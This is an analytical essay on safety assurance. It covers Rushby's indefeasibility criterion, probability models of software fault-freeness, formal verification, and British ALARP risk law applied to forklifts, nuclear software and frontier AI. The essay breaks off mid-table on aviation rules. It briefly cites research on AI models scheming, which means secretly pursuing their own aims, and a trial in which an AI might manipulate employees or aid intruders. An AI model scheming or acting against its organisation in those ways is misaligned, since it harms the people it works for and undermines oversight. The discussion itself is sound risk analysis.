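Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, would like engineers to know that a system is safe. But knowledge requires truth, and only an omniscient being could be sure that a safety claim is true, so he drops the truth requirement and focuses on justification. He argues that a safety argument should be indefeasible, meaning that no new information would change people's minds about it or, "more realistically", that they cannot imagine any that would. He thinks engineers would blame Gettier cases such as the stopped clock on weak justification, because nobody asked whether the clock was working.

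The strict wording of the criterion requires an argument that no information could overturn. If a certified forklift is in fact dangerous, learning of the danger would change the inspector's mind, so an argument that meets this standard must have a true conclusion. The strict wording therefore brings back the requirement that Rushby gave up, that the safety claim be true. The realistic wording does not, because a danger that nobody can imagine doesn't count against the argument. An inspector could satisfy it completely and still certify a dangerous forklift. Kaas and Habli keep the truth requirement and ask only for a reliable process, whereas Rushby drops it and asks for much more justification.

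Some defeaters are misleading. Rushby borrows an example from philosophy in which we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to us, his mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement would undermine our belief that Tom stole the book, except that she has dementia and there is no twin. Philosophers have struggled to say which defeaters should count, and Rushby leaves the problem to them. He expects a good safety case to record why its authors dismissed each doubt, so that reviewers can deal quickly with false alarms.

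### Confining doubt to the evidence

Suppose the forklift's manufacturer claims that its braking software is correct. In a similar example, Rushby lists three pieces of evidence: test results, a description of how the testers chose the tests, and records showing that they tested the same version that customers receive. The tests are only a sample, but the manufacturer can run more of them and judge how much they help. No number of tests will help if the versions don't match, or if the equipment that decides whether each test passed is faulty, like the dead collision sensor on the test track. Rushby calls this "noetic" defeat and wants engineers to eliminate it, whereas they need only manage the incompleteness of a sample.

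To weigh evidence E for a claim C, Rushby suggests comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

(P(E given C) − P(E given not C)) / (P(E given C) + P(E given not C))

Suppose correct software would certainly pass the manufacturer's tests. If faulty software would pass them half the time, the score is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If faulty software would pass them only 1% of the time, the score is 0.98. Rushby admits engineers can seldom give credible figures for these probabilities. In practice, skilled people decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and he thinks working through numerical examples would improve their judgment.

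Once the evidence is strong enough, Rushby wants every further step in the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Many engineers require only that the smaller claims "strongly suggest" the larger one, which he thinks leaves room for a defeater. For example, an aircraft can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. A claim about timing is easier to break down. If three subsystems run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, they will meet a limit of 10 milliseconds as long as passing data between them adds no more than 1 millisecond, a condition the argument has to state.

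Hazards are harder, because nobody has a complete list of them. Rushby would write the step as "if the forklift deals with every hazard on this list, and the list is complete, then the forklift is safe". This step is deductive, and the doubt is now about whether the list is complete. Engineers can support the claim that it is with evidence about the method they used to look for hazards, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked before.

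### Doubts that nobody has thought of

The obvious objection is that nobody can tell whether they have thought of all the "unknown unknowns". Rushby replies that the criterion is valuable because it is so demanding: engineers must argue that they have thought of everything. He considers a similar problem with scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if an unyielding material encases part of it or someone is hammering one end flat, and the possible exceptions are endless. Rushby concedes that engineers cannot be sure they have identified every assumption. He would still rather they commit to a list and declare "this is where we make our stand" than add that there may be others.

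This is good advice for writing an argument, because reviewers can more easily challenge a claim of completeness when it is explicit. But it moves the doubt without reducing it. A method that found the hazards of earlier forklifts may not reveal that a camera misses people in orange jackets, especially if those forklifts had no cameras. The risk from unlisted hazards is still unquantified, and the inspector still has to judge whether the search for them was good enough.

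The trial by Barrett and colleagues shows how a team can miss hazards that are easy to imagine. It concerned a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI model to write some of its software. The team built a safety argument and held a session to think of objections to it. When they then compared the argument with a report on insider risk, the danger that employees will harm their own organisation, they realised they had not considered whether the AI might influence employees, teach malicious ones new skills or help an outsider gain access to the company's systems. The exercise suggests that whether people can think of an objection depends heavily on what they have read, but it involved four people over 12 weeks, so it doesn't establish how often such gaps occur.

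Rushby recognises that AI makes the problem worse. His method requires engineers to list the contingencies in advance, which is difficult when machine learning produces software that nobody can readily interpret, or when the system operates on a busy road. He suggests gathering and assessing some of the evidence while the system is running. Regulators who accept safety cases may also ask for less than he does. The British Ministry of Defence, in a definition he quotes, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" and doesn't mention indefeasibility.

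### The chance of surviving many demands

A certifier also needs to know what a convincing argument implies about accidents. Rushby uses a formula that he credits to Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults, and let f be its chance of failing on any one demand if it does have faults. A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act, such as a person stepping in front of the forklift. Software without faults never fails, and faulty software survives n independent demands with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The overall probability of surviving n demands is therefore:

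p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the argument justifies 90% confidence that the braking software has no faults, and faulty software would fail once in 10,000 demands. The table compares this with software that certainly has faults.

| Number of demands | Probability of no failure if p = 0.9 | Probability of no failure if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | Almost 0 |

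The probability never falls below p, however long the software is in use. An argument that software has no faults can therefore support predictions that would otherwise require an impractical amount of testing. But if a regulator approves ten designs, each with p = 0.9, it should expect one of them to have faults. Rushby therefore also wants evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it had faults.

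Engineers seldom know f. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to make a safe prediction without it, using p and the number of demands the software has already survived. If f were high, the software would probably have failed by now, and if f were very low, it would probably survive future demands too. The worst case is a value in between, and assuming that value guarantees that the prediction is not too optimistic.

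With p = 0.9, software that has run without failure for some period has a better than 95% chance of doing so for another period of the same length. For example, after 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst value of f for the next 1,000 is about 7 in 10,000, which gives a 97% chance of no failure in them. The chance of no failure in the next 10,000 is at least 93%, and over longer periods the guaranteed chance falls towards 90%. A regulator could therefore approve a small fleet for a few months and extend the approval as experience accumulates.

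These predictions depend on the value of p, which is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that nobody can be certain a product has no faults, even when it has none. Engineers may cite earlier products that have run for years without failing, but those products could have faults that have not yet caused a failure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) likewise write of "the inevitability of uncertainty" and expect expert judgment to remain important.

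Rushby takes p = 0.9 to mean that if ten systems passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. He concedes that nobody can demonstrate this definitively. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed testing the underlying theory by experiment.

### Calculating confidence from the argument

One way to estimate p might be to assign a level of confidence to each piece of evidence in the safety case and combine them mathematically. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods for doing this. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' examples and then altered them. Nine of the methods gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could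 reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose. The study therefore doesn't support Rushby's later claim that all 12 methods could give implausible results.

One altered example involved 21 hazards. With reasonably good evidence about all of them, the safety claim scored 0.801 out of 1 under the method. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard very bad, the score fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still rated acceptable. They then counted 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, and the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

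Doubts about the list of hazards barely changed the result of another method. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A third method used a questionnaire about the people who compiled the list. It could give the highest rating to the work of two engineers known to be incompetent, because one question was only whether information about their competence existed.

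Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these failures arise because the methods calculate confidence in arguments that nobody has first checked for soundness. In their approach, people check the logic and look for defeaters before calculating anything, so they would already have rejected an argument whose list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. Their new method gives more plausible figures, with 89.9% confidence in safety when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. They no longer recommend their earlier method for general use because it gave very low figures for any large argument.

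Graydon and Holloway would want more than sensible answers to known examples. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether unimportant choices in setting out the argument change the results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby treat their figures as a supplement to human review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more work is needed. A regulator should be wary of taking p from such a calculation alone.

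### Doubts that stay on the record

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed the indefeasibility criterion into a method called Assurance 2.0. Their paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) describes how developers and reviewers record their doubts. Someone who doubts a claim attaches an objection to it, and the software treats that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. If the objection is right, the developers have to change the argument and perhaps the system. If it is wrong, they can keep it on record, with the answer, for later reviewers.

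The developers can also accept an objection as a residual doubt if the risk of being wrong about it is low enough. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four levels:

- Significant: a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern, so the developers must eliminate or reduce it.
- Minor: each doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. If people have to review warnings that an automatic checker couldn't resolve, 10 might be acceptable but not 100.
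- Manageable: a group of minor risks whose total is below the threshold.
- Negligible: the risks are trivial even in large numbers, as complaints about programming style might be.

Only manageable and negligible risks may remain at the end. An "indefeasible" argument can therefore contain doubts, and someone has to decide how much risk from them is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2025 that "indefeasible assurance does not amount to certainty", and set a threshold that balances confidence against cost. This is very close to judging whether the risk is acceptable, but developers must also record each known doubt and justify leaving it unresolved.

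Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter version in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They count a claim as true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, and otherwise as uncertain. Their example is an AI tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The tool finds about as many cracks as experts do from the same photographs, but the experts might find more by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain.

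Hafver and colleagues would reject any argument that still contains uncertain claims. They allow assumptions that somebody can enforce or monitor, such as that the photographs cover the whole area. Their rule comes closer to requiring knowledge than Assurance 2.0 does, but they have not yet tested it on real cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula for the possibility that the safety argument itself is wrong. If P is the probability that it is correct, the overall risk is:

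P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose an argument concludes that the forklift has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone in a year. The inspector is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the chance would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Further safety features would hardly reduce this figure if they lowered the risk only when the argument is correct, so the inspector would do better to look for mistakes in the argument.

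A detailed record also has limited use if the person who signs the certificate can't follow it. Barrett and colleagues accept that nobody can check every part of a complex system, so they let a decision-maker rely on other people's understanding if the decision-maker explains why that trust is justified. A chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues don't say how the chief executive could show that this trust is justified.

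In their trial, people who had helped write the safety argument discovered gaps in their own understanding when they had to explain it. The objections also changed the team's decision from whether the whole company could use the AI model to only whether to pay for more safety controls and evidence, which might support using it later.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Mathematical proof can remove almost all doubt about whether a program meets its specification. Engineers write the specification in mathematical language and prove that the program meets it for every input the proof covers, including inputs nobody has tested. A separate program, called a proof checker, examines each step, so readers have to trust the checker but not the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

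The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and processor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification requires (*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, 2009). The work took about 20 person-years. They assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor, worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler.

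In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, an attack that can steal secrets by measuring tiny differences in how long a processor takes to perform operations. The seL4 proofs used a model of the hardware that left out these timing differences, so they remained mathematically correct but gave no protection against the attack.

A certifier could know that a proof is correct and still have little idea whether the system is safe, because the proof may cover only a small part of what the certifier needs to know. Suppose the forklift's manufacturer proves that its braking software cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, and software without memory errors may still brake too late.

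The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, pointed out that mathematics can at most show that a program satisfies a formal specification. People have to judge by other means whether the specification describes something useful.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, separates four claims that all have to be true if a system is to do what its customer wants:

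1. The requirements match what the customer intends.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The finished system meets the specification, given the assumptions.

Proof can help with the third and fourth claims, because they compare documents that engineers can write in mathematical language. It cannot establish the first, which concerns what people want, or the second, which concerns the world outside the computer.

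Rushby counts a system as free from faults only if all four claims are true. Suppose a proof makes the third and fourth certain, and engineers are 95% confident in each of the first two. If those two are independent, then p, the probability in the survival formula that the system is free from faults, is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. To raise p, the engineers would have to study the customer's needs and the system's surroundings, because more proofs about the software would not help.

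### Proofs about the world around an AI system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from software to its effects on the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

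The forklift illustrates how this might work. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second and, once it brakes, slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops in 1 second after covering 1 metre. The world model assumes that people walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second, so someone walking straight towards the forklift covers at most 1.5 metres in that time. If the forklift starts to brake when the person is at least 2.5 metres away, it will always stop before they meet.

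The proof is simple and, given its assumptions, correct. But someone running at 4 metres per second covers 4 metres before the forklift stops, so it would have to start braking 5 metres away. If a wet floor halved its braking power, it would need 5 metres even for someone walking. The proof also assumes that the forklift knows where people are. To prove that its cameras detect everyone, engineers would need a mathematical description of which images contain a person, and nobody has a complete one.

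Andrew Dickson makes this objection in general terms in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs apply to symbols, so their value in the physical world depends on how well the symbols represent it. Dickson argues that the AI threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model adequately, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For example, a proof that an AI system will never help create a dangerous virus might require a model of human biology.

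The objection is stronger for a general-purpose AI model than for a machine like the forklift, whose movements engineers can describe with a few equations. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so it would avoid Navaie's objection to finite testing, but engineers would still have to define mathematically which of the model's answers would cause harm.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a world model need not be accurate as long as its errors overstate the danger. The forklift's designers could assume that anyone might sprint towards it at 10 metres per second. It would then have to start braking whenever someone came within 11 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. The designers could instead include the probability that someone will run, but they would need evidence for that figure, and for a new warehouse they might have none. Before writing the proof, someone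 has to choose the maximum running speed it will cover, and that choice depends on how much risk is acceptable in exchange for a useful forklift.

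## British nuclear and workplace safety: risk as low as reasonably practicable

British law requires a company to keep reducing the risk from its forklifts or reactors until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, but it doesn't require proof that they will never hurt anyone. Engineers describe a risk reduced this far as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Statutes usually say "so far as is reasonably practicable" instead, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, applies the same tests to both phrases.

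### A death in a coal mine

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A colliery timberman had died when the side of an underground road collapsed because of a hidden defect. The Coal Mines Act 1911 made the mine's owner liable unless it could prove that securing the road was not reasonably practicable. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the British legal-advice organisation CASCAIDr, the Board lost because its officials had never considered whether to support this road, although more than half of the existing roads had supports.

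Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the owner should give to cost.

The Board could have won, despite the death and the hidden defect, by showing that supports would have cost grossly more than the risk justified. It did not have to know that the road was safe, but an honest belief that it was safe would not have been enough. ALARP is therefore an acceptable-risk judgment, but a demanding one, because the owner has to make the comparison and be able to defend it, and loses if the evidence is too poor to settle the question.

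### Why "tolerable" does not mean "safe"

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). In HSE's sense, tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". The ISO/IEC guide uses the two words interchangeably, so a reader who knows only that guide could easily misread a British safety report.

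HSE later extended this approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which divides risks into three regions.

| Region | Worker's yearly risk of death | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The company reduces the risk or stops, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | The company reduces the risk until it is ALARP, and reviews it periodically |
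| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

A worker whose risk of being killed by the job was just under 1 in 1,000 every year would have about a 4% chance of dying from it over 40 years. Few people would call that job safe, yet the risk could be tolerable. HSE notes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries have much lower risks. In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438.

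HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The limit therefore rests on a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

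Public concern can also lead to strict regulation of a fairly small risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, even though few people had died in such activities before. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that society expects from organisations that look after young people.

### The company makes the case

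The company that creates a risk, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls the duty holder, must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE assesses the argument and can reject it or stop the work, but the courts make the final decision. In American nuclear licensing, by contrast, the regulator itself must find "reasonable assurance" of safety.

Most companies do not calculate whether a further precaution is worth its cost. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new inspectors, tells them to compare a company's precautions with good practice, meaning the standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law. A company that wants to use a different method must show that it works at least as well. If a new technology has no established good practice of its own, the company follows whatever existing practice applies and then compares the cost of each further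 measure with the risk it would remove.

A company cannot argue that it is too poor to pay for a measure, because HSE wants rich and poor companies to meet the same standard. But it can argue that adding a feature to old equipment costs more than designing it into new equipment. Suppose a better camera adds £2,000 to the price of a new forklift, but fitting one to an old forklift costs £40,000. The risk from the old forklift might be ALARP without the camera, while the risk from the new one is not. Warehouse staff therefore can't tell how large a risk is just from knowing that it is ALARP, and they would need the yearly figure as well.

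It is also hard to say what would count as knowing that a risk is ALARP. Kaas and Habli's approach, in which people settle the value judgments first, works for a limit of 1 in 1,000. But HSE has no formula for when a cost is "grossly" disproportionate, and expects companies to argue each case. An inspector might know a forklift's risk and the price of every available improvement, and still not know whether a court would agree that the owner had done enough.

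### Putting a price on a risk

Suppose 100 people work in a warehouse, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of being killed by a forklift. Better brakes would halve that risk and last for 20 years. The owner can work out how much to spend on them as follows:

- Each person's yearly risk falls by 1 in 20,000.
- Over 20 years, the brakes prevent 100 × 20 × 1/20,000 = 0.1 expected deaths.
- At an illustrative £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £200,000.
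- If costs become grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the owner must be willing to spend up to £600,000.

The £2 million is close to the official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. Most of this represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers lost output and other financial costs. HSE stresses that such figures do not put a price on any particular person. In 2001 it used £1 million, meaning that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

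The multiplier of 3 is called a disproportion factor. HSE told the Sizewell B inquiry that it would use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. These factors are rules of thumb, and the courts have never endorsed a specific one. With a factor of 10, the warehouse owner would have to spend up to £2 million on the same brakes.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt another 300 less badly. Its estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year. Preventing it is worth £9,283 over the plant's 25-year life, so even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend only about £93,000. If the explosion were ten times as likely, the figure would be £930,000. The required spending therefore depends heavily on a frequency estimate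 that nobody can check by observation, because such explosions are so rare.

HSE does not let a company rely on this arithmetic alone. A cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, poor engineering or a failure to follow good practice. HSE also limits which costs the company may count. For instance, the company may include production lost while fitting the brakes, but not if it could have fitted them during planned maintenance.

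### When nobody knows the risk

Suppose the warehouse switches to a new kind of driverless forklift. Experts can say only that each worker's yearly risk of death is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. The brakes would still halve that risk, and they cost £300,000.

| Yearly risk of death | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit | Most the owner must spend, with a factor of 3 | Must the owner buy the brakes? |
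|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | £200 | £600 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | £20,000 | £60,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | £200,000 | £600,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | £2 million | £6 million | Yes |

The brakes become compulsory when the risk exceeds 1 in 20,000, and the experts cannot say whether it does. Choosing a middle value doesn't help much. The middle power of ten is 1 in 100,000, which makes the brakes unnecessary, but averaging the highest and lowest estimates gives about 1 in 2,000, which makes them compulsory. Raising the disproportion factor from 3 to 10 wouldn't help either, because at the lowest estimate the owner would still have to spend only £2,000. The estimates also touch all three of HSE's regions, from broadly acceptable to the edge of unacceptable.

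HSE tells companies to do a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different assumptions. Its checklist warns that some estimates may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless a company has already used the most pessimistic value, it cannot rule out a measure whose cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor. The middle estimate of the risk gives the warehouse owner a limit of £60,000, and the brakes cost five times that, £300,000. But the true risk could be 100 times the middle estimate, so the owner has not made a convincing case for leaving out the brakes.

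When the uncertainty is too great for HSE's usual methods of assessing risk, HSE applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive action. HSE must have good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, based on evidence or a plausible account of how it could happen. Inspectors then construct credible scenarios, from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. The harder it is to estimate the likelihood, the more they concentrate on the consequences, and at the extreme they assume that the event will happen. For example, they might treat a suspected carcinogen as a known one.

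This gives the owner an incentive to find out more, since a study showing that the risk was below 1 in 20,000 could save £300,000. But if the true risk from the forklift is 1 in 10 million and the owner doesn't find out, they will have spent £300,000 for a benefit worth £200. HSE itself criticises standards based on unrealistic worst cases, which exaggerate risks and can impose disproportionate costs. HSE leaves it to judgment how pessimistic a credible scenario should be, so two competent inspectors might reasonably disagree.

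HSE distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from ignorance, in which nobody has thought of the hazard, so no pessimistic estimate can cover it. To address ignorance, HSE consults people from many disciplines and publishes its reasoning early, so that outsiders can point out what it has missed. This is less ambitious than requiring engineers to argue that their list of hazards is complete, as Rushby does, but it would help with the kind of gap that Barrett and colleagues found in their trial.

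### Limiting the claims for Sizewell B's software

Sizewell B, which began producing electricity in 1995, has a computer-based system that shuts the reactor down if instruments detect a dangerous condition. A second system, built without software, can also do so in many emergencies. The first system's software had roughly 100,000 lines of code, and the nuclear inspectors, who then worked for HSE, had to decide how much they could rely on it.

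The original target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. The inspectors would not credit the software with that much reliability, and the safety case eventually relied on a figure of one failure in 1,000. The software might easily have met the original target, but the evidence didn't justify relying on it to do so.

By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 clean tests would support the weaker claim with 95% confidence, and the stronger claim would need 30,000. But each test has to simulate a realistic emergency, and the tests must not share the software's mistakes. If engineers had misunderstood how the reactor behaves in some accident, they might have written the same error into both the software and the tests, and the tests would not have revealed it, however many the software passed.

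The lower figure makes the second system more important. Suppose the reactor needs to shut down once a year. If the software fails once in 1,000 demands and nothing else can stop the reactor, the reactor will fail to shut down about once in 1,000 years. If a second system fails equally often and independently, both will fail together about once in a million years. As with Chen's three aircraft computers, a shared cause of failure would invalidate this calculation, which is a good reason to build the second system without software.

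A limit of this kind deals with unquantified risk by replacing an indefensible probability with a more pessimistic one that people can defend. It also suits anyone who wants certifiers to have knowledge. An inspector who could not know that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands might still know that it fails less than once in 1,000, because that claim leaves more room for error. But the method works only if someone can defend the pessimistic figure, and for a new AI system, inspectors might have no good evidence even for 1 in 1,000.

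### AI in British nuclear plants

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over nuclear regulation from HSE, still places the idea of tolerable risk "at the heart" of its decisions. It has begun to consider how that idea applies to AI. ONR (2025) announced in September that it had won £261,028 in government funding to study AI that interprets images and classifies data. The project used "regulatory sandboxing", in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone deploys it widely. ONR had tried the same approach in 2023. ONR (2026) published the new project's results in May.

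The final report, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), keeps the existing rules. A company that wants to use AI must still show that the risks are ALARP, and it may need to add protection while people learn how the system behaves. ONR expects the company to manage any extra uncertainty within a "demonstrably tolerable and ALARP risk envelope". ONR found no fundamental reason why either of the two proposed uses would be incompatible with British regulation. Both used machine learning to interpret images, so the finding provides little evidence about an AI system that operates a reactor. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

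The *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, is more cautious. Its table rates risks by how much a failure would affect safety and whether anyone would notice it. A safety-critical failure gets a medium rating if operators can detect it and a high rating if they cannot. The table leaves out how often a system fails because this may be hard to determine for AI, especially when the system receives data unlike its training data.

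This is a sensible way to decide which systems need the most scrutiny, but it doesn't provide the number that the brakes calculation needs. If a company doesn't know how often an AI system will fail, it can't say how many deaths a safety measure would prevent. It would have to use a pessimistic figure, as the inspectors did at Sizewell B, or limit the damage by other means, such as letting the AI system recommend a shutdown but never prevent one. Adelard suggests starting with systems that have at most limited control, and thinks AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical uses.

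ONR also faces pressure to approve projects faster. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government accepted a review's finding that nuclear regulation had become "overly cautious". ONR promises in its 2026/27 corporate plan to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation". Neither statement changes the law on ALARP, but that law doesn't set the disproportion factor or the degree of pessimism, so regulators could become more lenient on both without new legislation.

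### Unbounded harm and frontier AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, propose applying ALARP to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They criticise existing frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it passed its tests. Under their proposal, developers would record hazards from the start, try to eliminate them, reduce the risk from those that remain and then decide whether to accept the residual risk.

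Feakins and colleagues recognise that if there is even a negligible chance that a model will wipe out humanity, the severity of the harm "would appear to be infinite". They write that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may decide that reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate and release the model anyway.

However, the arithmetic points the other way. Let C be the cost of a safety measure, F the disproportion factor, d the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of disaster, and S the harm in money. The developer can refuse the measure only if:

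C > F × d × S

If S is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any d above zero. No finite cost can exceed it, so the developer would have to pay for every measure that reduced the risk at all. The developer also could not use the calculation to decide which measure to buy first, because one that halved the risk and one that reduced it by a billionth would both have infinite value.

Delaying release would presumably reduce the risk too, so a developer might never be allowed to release anything. HSE's guidance provides a partial exception, because under it inspectors cannot use ALARP to block a business whose essence depends on a dangerous design. A developer might argue that releasing models is the essence of its business, but it would still have to take all the other measures. It also could not cite the model's possible benefits to the public as a reason to skip them, because HSE's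 checklist includes only costs to the company itself.

Feakins and colleagues could reply that the harm is enormous but finite. At £2 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people come to £16,000 trillion. A measure that reduced the probability of this by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, worth £16 billion, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £160 billion on it. If the reduction were only one in a billion, the limit would fall to £160 million. A measure costing £1 billion would therefore be compulsory in the first case and unnecessary in the second, and nobody can measure the probability of human extinction well enough to tell which case applies. The £2 million figure is also poorly suited to this calculation, because HSE designed it for small reductions in individual risk and it excludes future generations.

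HSE's upper limit on risk deals with extreme harm better than ALARP does. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE criticises purely economic tests for having no such limit. It believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood". Such a risk belongs in the unacceptable region, where no benefit would normally justify it and a calculation about costs cannot make it acceptable.

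Setting a limit for frontier AI would also be difficult. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never intended its figure to be extrapolated that far, and no developer could show that it met such a limit. AI companies currently choose their own risk thresholds, but under British law a regulator or a court can overrule a company's view of what is tolerable.

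ALARP is more useful when the harm is limited and developers can measure improvement. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a new training method reduced scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Under the rule in *Edwards*, the developer would first have to find out the cost of reducing the figure further and show that it was grossly disproportionate. A developer that had never investigated that cost would be in the same position as the Coal Board.

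## Airliners: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

British law lets a company argue about how much safety is worth paying for. Airliner manufacturers have less scope to argue this, because American and European rules set a tolerable-risk threshold. A failure that would kill several people must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer can test an aircraft long enough to show it meets this threshold. For software, regulators don't ask for a failure probability.

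### What the rule requires

In August 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, brought its system safety rule closer to that of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), so that manufacturers can mostly use the same evidence for both (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024). The rule covers "failure conditions", the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people around it. The worse the effect, the less likely it must be. The FAA's accompanying guide, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the probabilities.

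| Failure condition | Typical effect | Must be no more likely than | Rough limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
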